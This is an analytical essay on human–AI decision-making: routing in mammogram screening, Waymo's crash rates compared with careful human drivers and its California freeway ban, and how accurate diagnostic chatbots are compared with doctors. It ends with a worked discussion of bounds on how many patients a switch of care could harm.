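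A mixture of the human and the algorithm that beats the algorithm alone cannot improve on the human for every group. To do so, the algorithm would have to be better than the human in every group, and then the mixture could not beat the algorithm. In the example, the second group's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.13 when the human starts using the algorithm. Perfect routing would leave this group with the human, so its loss would stay at 0.02.

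Donahue and colleagues assume that the combined loss in each regime lies between the two parties' losses. Alur and colleagues' method can achieve a lower loss than either party, because it learns how much a doctor's answer should change the estimate. In the set of 100 patients, the doctor's yes-or-no answers and the models' 60% estimate both have an average squared error of 0.24, while the combined estimates of 80% and 30% have an error of 0.18.

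### Routing in breast screening

In 2023, Google researchers tested a routing system called CoDoC on past medical records. It used the AI's scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true diagnoses from earlier cases to learn at which scores the AI was more reliable than clinicians, and it sent the other cases to clinicians. On British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms for three of the five AI systems tested. Because the study used old records, it could not test how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases CoDoC sent them.

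The Swedish trial MASAI has since tested a more cautious kind of routing on new patients. Its final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10.

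About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to one radiologist rather than two, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, which fits the 44% reduction in reading work that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard group (1.76 per 1,000). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% with AI. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly ruled out such an increase but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

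Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, reports 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. That is 1.4 more per 1,000, but the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may help some of these women, while others may have had cancers that would never have harmed them.

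MASAI gives good evidence that an AI can decide which mammograms need a second radiologist, but it did not test leaving any of them to the AI alone. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms, so the trial can't separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of those marks. The same systematic review describes a different trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). If that holds elsewhere, a screening programme could consider leaving the lowest-risk mammograms to the AI, but it would first need to know how the AI and the radiologists compare on those mammograms.

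### When the expert changes

A router learns from a human's past performance, which may be a poor guide to their current performance. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

Suppose a model is right about 80% of a group of cases. A radiologist is right about 90% of them in the first half of a shift and 74% in the second. The average is 82%, so a router that ignores the time sends the radiologist every case, including those in the second half of the shift that the model would handle better. If the router switched to the model halfway through, accuracy would rise from 82% to 85%. The best rule is the same as before, except that the human's chance of being right now depends on the time t:

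*Send the case to the human when Pₜ(H = Y | x) ≥ maxᵧ P(Y = y | x)*

Mou and colleagues trained routers that follow this rule and tested them on chest X-rays from CheXpert. They simulated a radiologist whose accuracy fell during each working day and partly recovered after breaks, a pattern taken from a study of tired trainees. They measured the chance that the system ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. Taking the time into account raised that chance from 0.792 to 0.837 for general X-rays and from 0.774 to 0.807 for those from an emergency department.

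The benefit in a real hospital may be smaller because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. They also tested routers on the recorded answers of three real people labelling everyday images. Adapting to changes in accuracy improved the results by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain could be due to chance.

In the image task, most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern over a session. Withholding all feedback about whether the person had been right lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A hospital whose radiologists tire at predictable times might therefore get most of the gain from a timetable. Feedback matters more when someone departs from their usual pattern, for example after a bad night.

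But the router gets feedback on the human's performance only from the cases it sends to the human. Mou and colleagues point out that a router that rarely sends cases to a tired expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered.

The same problem affects what a hospital knows about the model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose answers go unchecked unless the system sends the question to an expert. Suppose the model is right about 70% of a certain kind of question, and the system should let it answer only if it is right at least 80% of the time. The first five answers the expert checks have about a one in six chance of all being right. A system that relied on those five answers would leave all later questions of this kind to the model and never detect the mistake.

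To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts low and rises only as checked answers accumulate. Their system therefore consults the expert often at first. It also accounts for the expert's workload, since every question it passes on makes later ones wait. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an expert review when no other questions are waiting. The system should then consult the expert whenever the model's accuracy is below 90%. If a long queue makes a review three times as bad, the threshold falls to 70%. Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right, so their method doesn't account for mistakes an expert might make when tired.

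Experts may also join, leave or go off duty. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing between a model and whichever experts are available. The system learns only whether the one it chose was right, so it occasionally chooses at random to keep learning about the options that seem worse.

Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same simple type. But progress can be slow. In their general guarantee, the bound on the average shortfall halves only when the number of cases grows eightfold. In medicine, each random choice may also send a patient to the option that currently looks worse. A hospital could learn much of the same by having radiologists check a random sample of the X-rays the model handled. This would take staff time,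 but it would not leave any patient with a reader the hospital trusts less.

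## Careful drivers and robotaxis

A hospital can decide for each X-ray who should read it, but a passenger in a robotaxi, a driverless car hailed with an app, hands over the whole trip and can't overrule the car's decisions along the way. The best evidence on robotaxis concerns Waymo, the only operator to publish detailed mileage. Its cars crash much less often per mile than people do in the same cities. But those people include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a sober, careful driver may wonder whether she would be safer driving herself.

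### The record in each city

By Waymo's count, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in 3.77 per million miles, so the Waymos had 82% fewer. The reduction is larger for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo's cars were in about 3, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. These figures cover only surface streets, because Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison.

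The human figure for injury crashes includes an upward correction, because people don't report about 32% of such crashes to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is also 82%, but Waymo made no correction there because there is no estimate of how many of these crashes go unreported. Waymo thinks human drivers probably leave more crashes unreported than robotaxi companies do, in which case the true reduction would be somewhat larger.

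Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. They therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biases the comparison against the robotaxis.

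That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The result applies only to Waymo. Other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

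The first three columns of figures below come from Waymo's count of injury crashes up to June 2026, and the last comes from the institute's study of all police-reportable crashes.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference | Difference in all reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
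| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not studied |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. The reduction is larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles mainly because, by Waymo's estimate, human drivers in San Francisco have many more injury crashes.

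That estimate depends heavily on which human miles it includes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and gets 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from location. Waymo's method seems more suitable for a ride across the centre of San Francisco, because a person driving herself would face the same streets, but it would exaggerate the risk of a drive through the suburbs.

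The apparent exception in Austin comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, when 1.9 would be expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate. Even if it was the same as Waymo's overall rate, there was about a one in six chance of two or more crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. This is a different measure, but it covers nearly forty times as many miles.

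### How good a driver has to be

By the institute's figures, a driver matches Waymo's crash rate if she crashes at 32% of the average human rate (1.28 divided by 4.06). Allowing for chance in Waymo's record, the matching rate is between 25% and 40% of the human average.

Avoiding drunk, distracted and aggressive driving is probably not enough to match a Waymo's crash rate, which is about 32% of the overall rate. Suppose such driving makes up 10% of all miles. For everyone else to average 32% of the overall crash rate, that 10% would have to account for more than 70% of all crashes. If it accounted for 40%, the other drivers would crash at two-thirds of the average rate, about twice as often as a Waymo.

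A driver also can't prevent every crash by driving well, since other people cause some of them. American police reports record about 1.8 vehicles per crash. If one driver is mainly responsible for each crash, about 44% of the drivers in crashes didn't cause them. A driver who never caused a crash, but was in crashes caused by others as often as average, would therefore still have 44% of the average crash rate, or 1.8 crashes per million miles. To match Waymo, she would also have to be in crashes caused by others almost 30% less often than average. She might manage that by leaving more space and expecting other drivers to make mistakes, but it is a demanding standard.

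Other people also seem to have caused most of Waymo's remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64. A driver who caused no crashes but was in the other 54 over the same distance would have 1.08 crashes per million miles, just 16% fewer than Waymo.

The break-even point is even lower for more serious crashes. It is about 18% of the average rate for injury crashes, by Waymo's count, and about 5% for crashes that set off an airbag in the car one is riding in, which are the crashes a passenger has most reason to fear. Someone who crashes half as often as a Waymo in car parks and traffic queues could still be right to take the Waymo if her few serious crashes would be worse than the Waymo's.

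Waymo's injury record makes its cars look safer than they would be for a passenger, for two reasons. First, 31 of the 64 cars in the institute's study were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. If all 64 had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 81% to roughly 74%. Second, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, where crashes do less damage.

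Empty cars matter in another way to a driver who cares about everyone's safety and not only her own, because a robotaxi has to drive to its passenger first. If it drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, each passenger mile carries the crash risk of two miles, and the break-even point doubles to about 63% of the average rate. The extra risk falls mostly on other people in the street.

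### Which drivers to compare with

The average of all drivers is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing typical human driving with Waymo's makes the roads safer. Teoh and colleagues distinguish that question from how Waymo compares with how well a human could drive. A careful driver's question is closer to the second, and several other benchmarks fit it better than the average does.

Newer cars tend to have better safety features, so their drivers are one group to compare with robotaxis. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly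 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average, a much smaller reduction than Waymo's.

Ride-hail drivers would be the most useful comparison for someone choosing between a Waymo and an Uber. They drive for a living but cover many miles late at night, so it isn't obvious whether they crash more or less than other drivers. Waymo says no public source gives these drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

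Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and is always looking at the danger. Its paper *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) presented a method for predicting how quickly such a driver would respond when a crash was imminent. Choi reports in *Waymo suggests its autonomous cars may be superhumanly safe* that the software did better than this ideal driver in simulated tests.

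This comparison covers only part of what a careful driver does. The model concerns how someone reacts once a collision is close, but much of careful driving is staying out of such situations, for example by slowing down beside a row of parked cars. No real person is always attentive, as the model driver is, and nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively, so Waymo can't calculate an ordinary crash rate for the model driver.

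Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim for safer roads overall than there would be without such vehicles. If careful and competent drivers crashed at 40% of the average driver's rate, a self-driving car that crashed at 50% of that rate could meet the second aim but miss the first.

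Figures like Waymo's 82% are good evidence on the second aim. The first is harder to test because crash databases don't record which drivers were careful and competent or how far they drove. The phrase "careful and competent" also resembles the test for careless driving in British law, which concerns how someone drove on a particular occasion. On that reading, a car with an excellent crash rate could still fall short by doing something no careful driver would do.

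### A driver said to be safer than a Waymo

TBPN Digest's *Waymo is 5x safer than the average driver* (2026), a summary of commentary from a technology talk show, puts Waymo at 0.75 injury crashes per million miles and the average driver at 4. It gives a rate of 0.5 for a married, college-educated woman of 60 who drives a large luxury SUV in Massachusetts on a Tuesday morning.

The digest attributes the data to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, but gives no count of crashes or miles for drivers who fit the whole description. It refers to "stacking" low-risk attributes to create a synthetic group, so the 0.5 appears to be calculated from separate statistics about age, sex, marriage and so on. The digest doesn't show the calculation, but the obvious method is to multiply the effects. If each of seven traits lowered the crash rate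 by only 26%, together they would bring it down from 4 to 0.49.

Multiplying is safe only if the effect of each trait is separate from the others. Suppose that younger drivers have 6 crashes per million miles and older drivers have 2, that each group drives half of all miles, and that marriage has no effect on driving. Married people drive a quarter of the younger group's miles and three-quarters of the older group's. They average 3 crashes per million miles, a quarter below the overall average of 4, only because more of them are older. Multiplying the overall average by one-half for age and three-quarters for marriage gives 1.5 for older married drivers, but their true rate is 2. The estimate is too low because it counts age twice. With seven overlapping traits, the error could be much larger. It could also go in the other direction if some traits strengthen each other's effects.

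The trips are not comparable either. Waymo's average includes Saturday nights in San Francisco, while the woman's rate is for a weekday morning in Massachusetts. If light traffic and sober drivers make her safer at that hour, they would probably make a Waymo safer too. She needs to compare her rate with a Waymo's rate on the same trip, which could be well below the company's overall average.

The way crashes are counted could also remove her lead. If the 0.5 figure includes only crashes reported to the police, the correction that Waymo applies to its human benchmark would raise it to 0.74, almost the same as Waymo's 0.75. Some drivers may well be safer than a Waymo, but the 0.5 figure is a poor reason for a particular woman of 60 to believe she is one of them.

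### What a clean record shows

A driver's own history might seem better evidence than her demographic group. Suppose she has driven 200,000 miles on surface streets without a police-reportable crash. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of r per million miles, the chance of having none in m million miles is:

*P(no crash) = e^(−rm)*

An average driver, with a rate of 4.06, would expect 0.81 crashes over that distance and have a 44% chance of none. A driver at the break-even rate of 1.28 would expect 0.26 crashes and have a 77% chance of none. A clean record is only about 1.7 times as likely for the driver at the break-even rate as for the average one.

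If one driver in ten crashed at the break-even rate and the other nine at the average rate, 200,000 miles without a crash would raise the chance that a driver is the one at the break-even rate from 10% to only 16%. It would take about 830,000 miles, or 69 years at 12,000 miles a year, before a clean record was ten times as likely for that driver as for an average one.

Her record may be even weaker evidence than this. The institute's rates leave out freeways, so her freeway miles don't count here. If half of the 200,000 miles were on freeways, the two probabilities would be closer together, at 67% and 88%. She also has to count crashes that other people caused, such as being hit from behind at a red light, because Waymo's figures include them. A single crash in the full 200,000 miles would lower the chance that she is the excellent driver from 10% to about 6%.

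Waymo's cars have driven plenty of miles, but with many different versions of the software, as the MIT automated-vehicle researcher Bryan Reimer points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*. In the institute's data, Waymo's rate was 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, though the 2023 figure comes from only 16 crashes. The break-even point, measured against human drivers in the same year, fell from 43% to 29%. A later software change could raise it again.

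Still, the driver's crash risk is much more uncertain than Waymo's. If safety is all she cares about, a careful driver who knows little else about her own crash risk should take the Waymo on surface streets in the cities it serves. She has more reason to do so when she is tired, because her crash risk may then be well above its usual level.

### Different kinds of crash

Waymo's safety advantage varies by type of crash. By its own count, it had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. A driver can't predict what kind of crash she might have, but she usually knows her route, and Waymo's advantage is probably larger on a trip with many busy intersections than on a slow crawl along a straight road.

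In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examines the types of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) at all robotaxi companies. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the types used in American police data. The comparison with human crashes covers 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The ranges reflect different ways of deciding which crashes were serious enough to count.

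In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Among human drivers, the two happen equally often.

Jang compares the mix of crashes so that the study can include companies that don't publish their mileage. But the mix can't show how often any kind of crash happens. In the institute's figures, other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human drivers, and even allowing for uncertainty, an increase is unlikely. Yet being hit from behind in a two-vehicle crash accounted for 13 of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 20%, compared with 11% of human drivers' crashes, because the reduction in other kinds of crash was even larger. On its own, that higher share could suggest that Waymos brake too sharply and get hit more often.

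The two measures are connected by the overall crash rates:

*Ratio of rates for one type = ratio of its shares × ratio of overall crash rates*

For being hit from behind, this is 1.9 × 0.32, or about 0.6. Without the mileage, the last number is unknown. If a company's cars crashed five times as often per mile as human drivers, single-vehicle crashes could make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes and still happen more often per mile.

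Jang also found a problem that affects any study based on these descriptions, including the institute's. The companies write the descriptions, and the language model seemed to follow their framing. In 26 crashes, separate data on where the vehicles made contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them. The institute's researchers read the same kind of description, so Waymo may have been the main contributor in more than 10 of its 64 crashes.

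### The freeway restriction

Waymo's cars have also made mistakes that don't appear in crash statistics. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026 its safety committee started reviewing six events from that month, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026), which describes cars driving onto closed ramps and into closed lanes. More cars entered construction zones on 18 May, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide.

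In June, Waymo recalled all 3,871 robotaxis that used its fifth-generation driving system. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter a construction zone at speed because the software might fail to recognise the zone or might put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software, and Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that freeway rides returned gradually from 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The cars had been off freeways for about two months following the May incidents.

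They did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

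On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state, calling its freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesman said the incidents had come after the earlier restrictions and corrective actions (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other cities too, but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel.

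The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV had given no timeline when Potter's article appeared on 18 November.

None of this contradicts the 82% reduction in injury crashes. That figure excludes freeways, and Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, so it would not have counted anyway. Even a record that included freeways and many collisions in construction zones might look almost as good. Suppose one mile in 1,000 runs through roadworks, where people crash 4 times per million miles and a robotaxi crashes 80 times. If the robotaxi has 1.28 crashes per million miles everywhere else, its overall rate is 1.36, still 67% below the human average of 4.06, even though a construction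 worker beside that road would face 20 times the usual risk.

Cars that share software can also repeat the same mistake, which human drivers seldom do. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but on Route 101, three Waymos entered the same closure. A long record of safe driving elsewhere is little evidence of what happens when many identical cars encounter a situation their software handles badly.

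The DMV's statement doesn't include figures on how often human drivers enter closed construction zones, and some certainly do, so the evidence doesn't prove that people are better than Waymos on freeways overall, or even near roadworks. The case for the restriction is that the same fault came back after Waymo tried to fix it, and the people most at risk were workers on foot who had not chosen to rely on the system. Also, a sober driver who sees cones across a lane will almost always stay out of it, which is the kind of conduct the British standard seems to require.

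Freeways are easy to recognise in advance, much as a broken leg is easy to check, so the DMV could restrict the cars there while more than half a million rides a week continued on surface streets across the country. But the restriction changes the comparison for a driver whose quickest route is a freeway, because the Waymo has to take surface streets instead. Suppose the average driver crashes half as often per mile on freeways as on surface streets, or about 2 times per million miles, and the Waymo's route is 25% longer. The Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles then become 1.6 for every million miles she would have driven on the freeway. She would break even at about 80% of the average freeway crash rate, instead of 32% of the average on surface streets, and many careful drivers could probably manage that. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds, though, so she might have fewer crashes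 than the Waymo and still face a greater risk of serious injury.

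## Patients choosing between a chatbot and a doctor

Unlike a robotaxi passenger, who hands over the whole trip, a patient who asks a chatbot about a symptom can still see a doctor afterwards. The patient has to decide whether to act on the chatbot's answer, and often whether to see a doctor at all. In several recent studies, AI systems diagnosed illnesses more accurately than doctors did, which seems to favour the chatbot.

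### Microsoft's diagnostic study

In a paper published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers tested their system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), on 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It named the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors working alone scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

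The cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the patient and must request anything else, such as an examination finding or a blood test, from a language model that has the full case file. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts, which chooses the questions and tests and revises its working hypotheses after each result.

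This is harder than diagnosing from all the facts at once, because a file that already contains a test for a rare infection shows that somebody suspected it. MAI-DxO's lead also doesn't seem to depend on ordering every possible test, since a version designed to limit costs still scored 81% on the complex cases.

The 2025 version of the study reported scores of 85.5% for the system and 20% for 21 experienced doctors. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those doctors had restricted access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. The *Science* paper answers part of this objection, since references raised the doctors' score by 14 points but left it at less than half the system's.

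The new comparison still didn't let doctors consult each other. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they were generalists, not specialists working together on a difficult case. The study is good evidence that the system diagnoses puzzling written cases much better than a generalist working alone. But hospitals rarely leave such cases to one generalist, who would probably refer the patient to a specialist.

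### Choosing a treatment

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the right action follows. In a study that *Science* published in April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared a 2024 OpenAI model with doctors at diagnosis and at managing care. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched or often beat the doctors at both. To test how well they managed care, the researchers asked the model and 46 doctors to plan what to do next in five written cases. The model scored 89%, and the doctors, who could use conventional resources such as search engines, scored 34%.

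That is a very large difference, but five cases cover little of medicine. The score also measures how well a written plan meets a marking scheme, and no patient received any of the plans.

The model's lead was smaller in the study's test on real patients' records. It reached a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The test included only 76 patients, so if the two sides erred independently, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told NPR that the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

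Hospital records are also an awkward standard for judging treatment. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, which tests an AI agent called MIRA, uses the procedures and medicines each patient received as part of its "ground truth". If an agent chose a better medicine than the hospital did, its choice would not match that standard. To find out whose choices are better for patients, researchers would have to assign some patients to the agent's choices and others to the hospital's, then follow what happens to them.

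### What a patient's choice adds

A patient is choosing between a chatbot and her own doctor, who may be better or worse than the average doctor in the MAI-DxO study. Her doctor can examine her, and may know that her blood pressure is always low or that a certain drug gave her a rash. But if the next appointment is three weeks away, without the chatbot she would have to wait that long for advice.

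Her case may also differ from the ones in the studies. A medical journal selects instructive cases, and a patient with a headache is much less likely to have a rare disease than the patients in those cases. A system could do very well on the journal's cases and still send many people with ordinary headaches for needless scans. The emergency cases are a better guide for most patients, although people with minor complaints seldom go to an emergency department.

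Patients also tend to consult a chatbot early, before anyone has examined or tested them. At that stage, the useful answer is often a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at producing this list. A high score on complete cases may therefore overstate how well a model will do at the start of an illness.

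Finally, the chatbot has to rely on what the patient tells it. In the Microsoft simulation, the answer to a question about chest pain comes from a case file that a doctor wrote. A real patient may not mention her chest pain because she thinks it is indigestion.

### When the public uses a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, measured how much this reduces accuracy. Participants read scenarios, from a set of ten written by doctors, in which they had symptoms. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

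The chatbots used GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta and Command R+ from Cohere. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |

Chatbot users did no better than the control group on either question. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one in nearly half of cases.

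Accuracy fell at two points in the conversation. First, people often left out important details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, compared with 95% when given the full scenario. Second, people named a relevant condition in only about a third of their final answers, so many missed the right suggestion even after seeing it.

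Small differences in wording could also greatly change the chatbot's advice. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to get emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients got better results than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which chatbot would work best with people. The Microsoft study also uses a language model to answer the questions, so its results call for some caution.

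The study had no group that saw a doctor, so it doesn't show that doctors would have done better. Doctors also depend on what patients tell them, though they can ask follow-up questions and examine the patient. The participants were acting out someone else's illness. Real patients might describe their own symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they don't have a written summary to copy.

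All three models date from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so people using them may do considerably better. But more medical knowledge alone would have done little to help people name a relevant condition more often, because the models already named one 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer chatbot would have to ask for details the patient has left out and make clear which of its suggestions matters most. MAI-DxO is designed to ask for missing information. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans to test it on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, but has not given a start date.

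Even without a user in between, the models chose the right action in only 56% of cases. This gives some support to a distinction that many American doctors make. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 physicians, respondents considered chatbots useful for patients' general questions about health and medicines. Many preferred patients to avoid them for tasks that require clinical judgement, and nearly half never wanted patients to use AI to interpret X-rays, scans or tissue samples. The survey did not test whether patients who follow these opinions do better.

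### How many patients could be worse off

Suppose a better trial randomly assigned thousands of patients to a doctor or to an AI system and recorded whether they recovered. If 60% recovered with the doctor and 70% with the system, switching to the system might help one patient in ten and make no difference to the rest, or it might help four in ten and harm three in ten. Both would produce the same figures.

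In *What's the Harm?* (2022), Nathan Kallus works out what such a trial can show about the share of people a change would harm. Let d be the share of patients who would do well with the doctor, s the share who would do well with the system, and h the share who would do well with the doctor but badly with the system. Nobody can observe h directly, because each patient receives only one kind of care, but d and s limit its possible values.

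Everyone counted in h would do badly with the system, so h cannot exceed 1 − s, or 30%. They would also all do well with the doctor, so h cannot exceed d, or 60%. The smaller limit applies, so h is at most 30%. For the lower limit, the patients who would do well with the doctor consist of those who would do well with both and those counted in h. The first group can't be larger than s, so h must be at least d − s. Here that is −10%, and since a share can't be negative, h can be zero. In general:

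*max(0, d − s) ≤ h ≤ min(d, 1 − s)*

Both limits are possible, as these three ways of dividing 100 patients show.

| | Well with both | Well only with the doctor | Well only with the system | Badly with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Outcomes unrelated | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 |
| Most harm | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

In every row, 60 patients do well with the doctor and 70 with the system. A larger trial would measure these rates more precisely, but it couldn't show which row is true.

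A patient who knows nothing more about herself should choose the system, because in all three rows her chance of doing well is 70% with the system and 60% with the doctor. The rows differ in how much she could gain from knowing more. Someone who could always pick the right option for each patient would succeed in 70% of cases in the first row and 100% in the last. Some of that gain may be impossible to get because, as with the coin tosses at the start, a patient's recovery can depend partly on luck.

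The differences between the rows matter more to a regulator. Suppose the regulator considers it twice as bad to harm a patient who would have done well with the doctor as to fail to help one who would have done badly. In every row, the system helps ten more patients per 100 than it harms. By the regulator's standard, it is worth approving if it harms fewer than ten per 100 and worth rejecting if it harms more, but the two averages don't show how many it harms.

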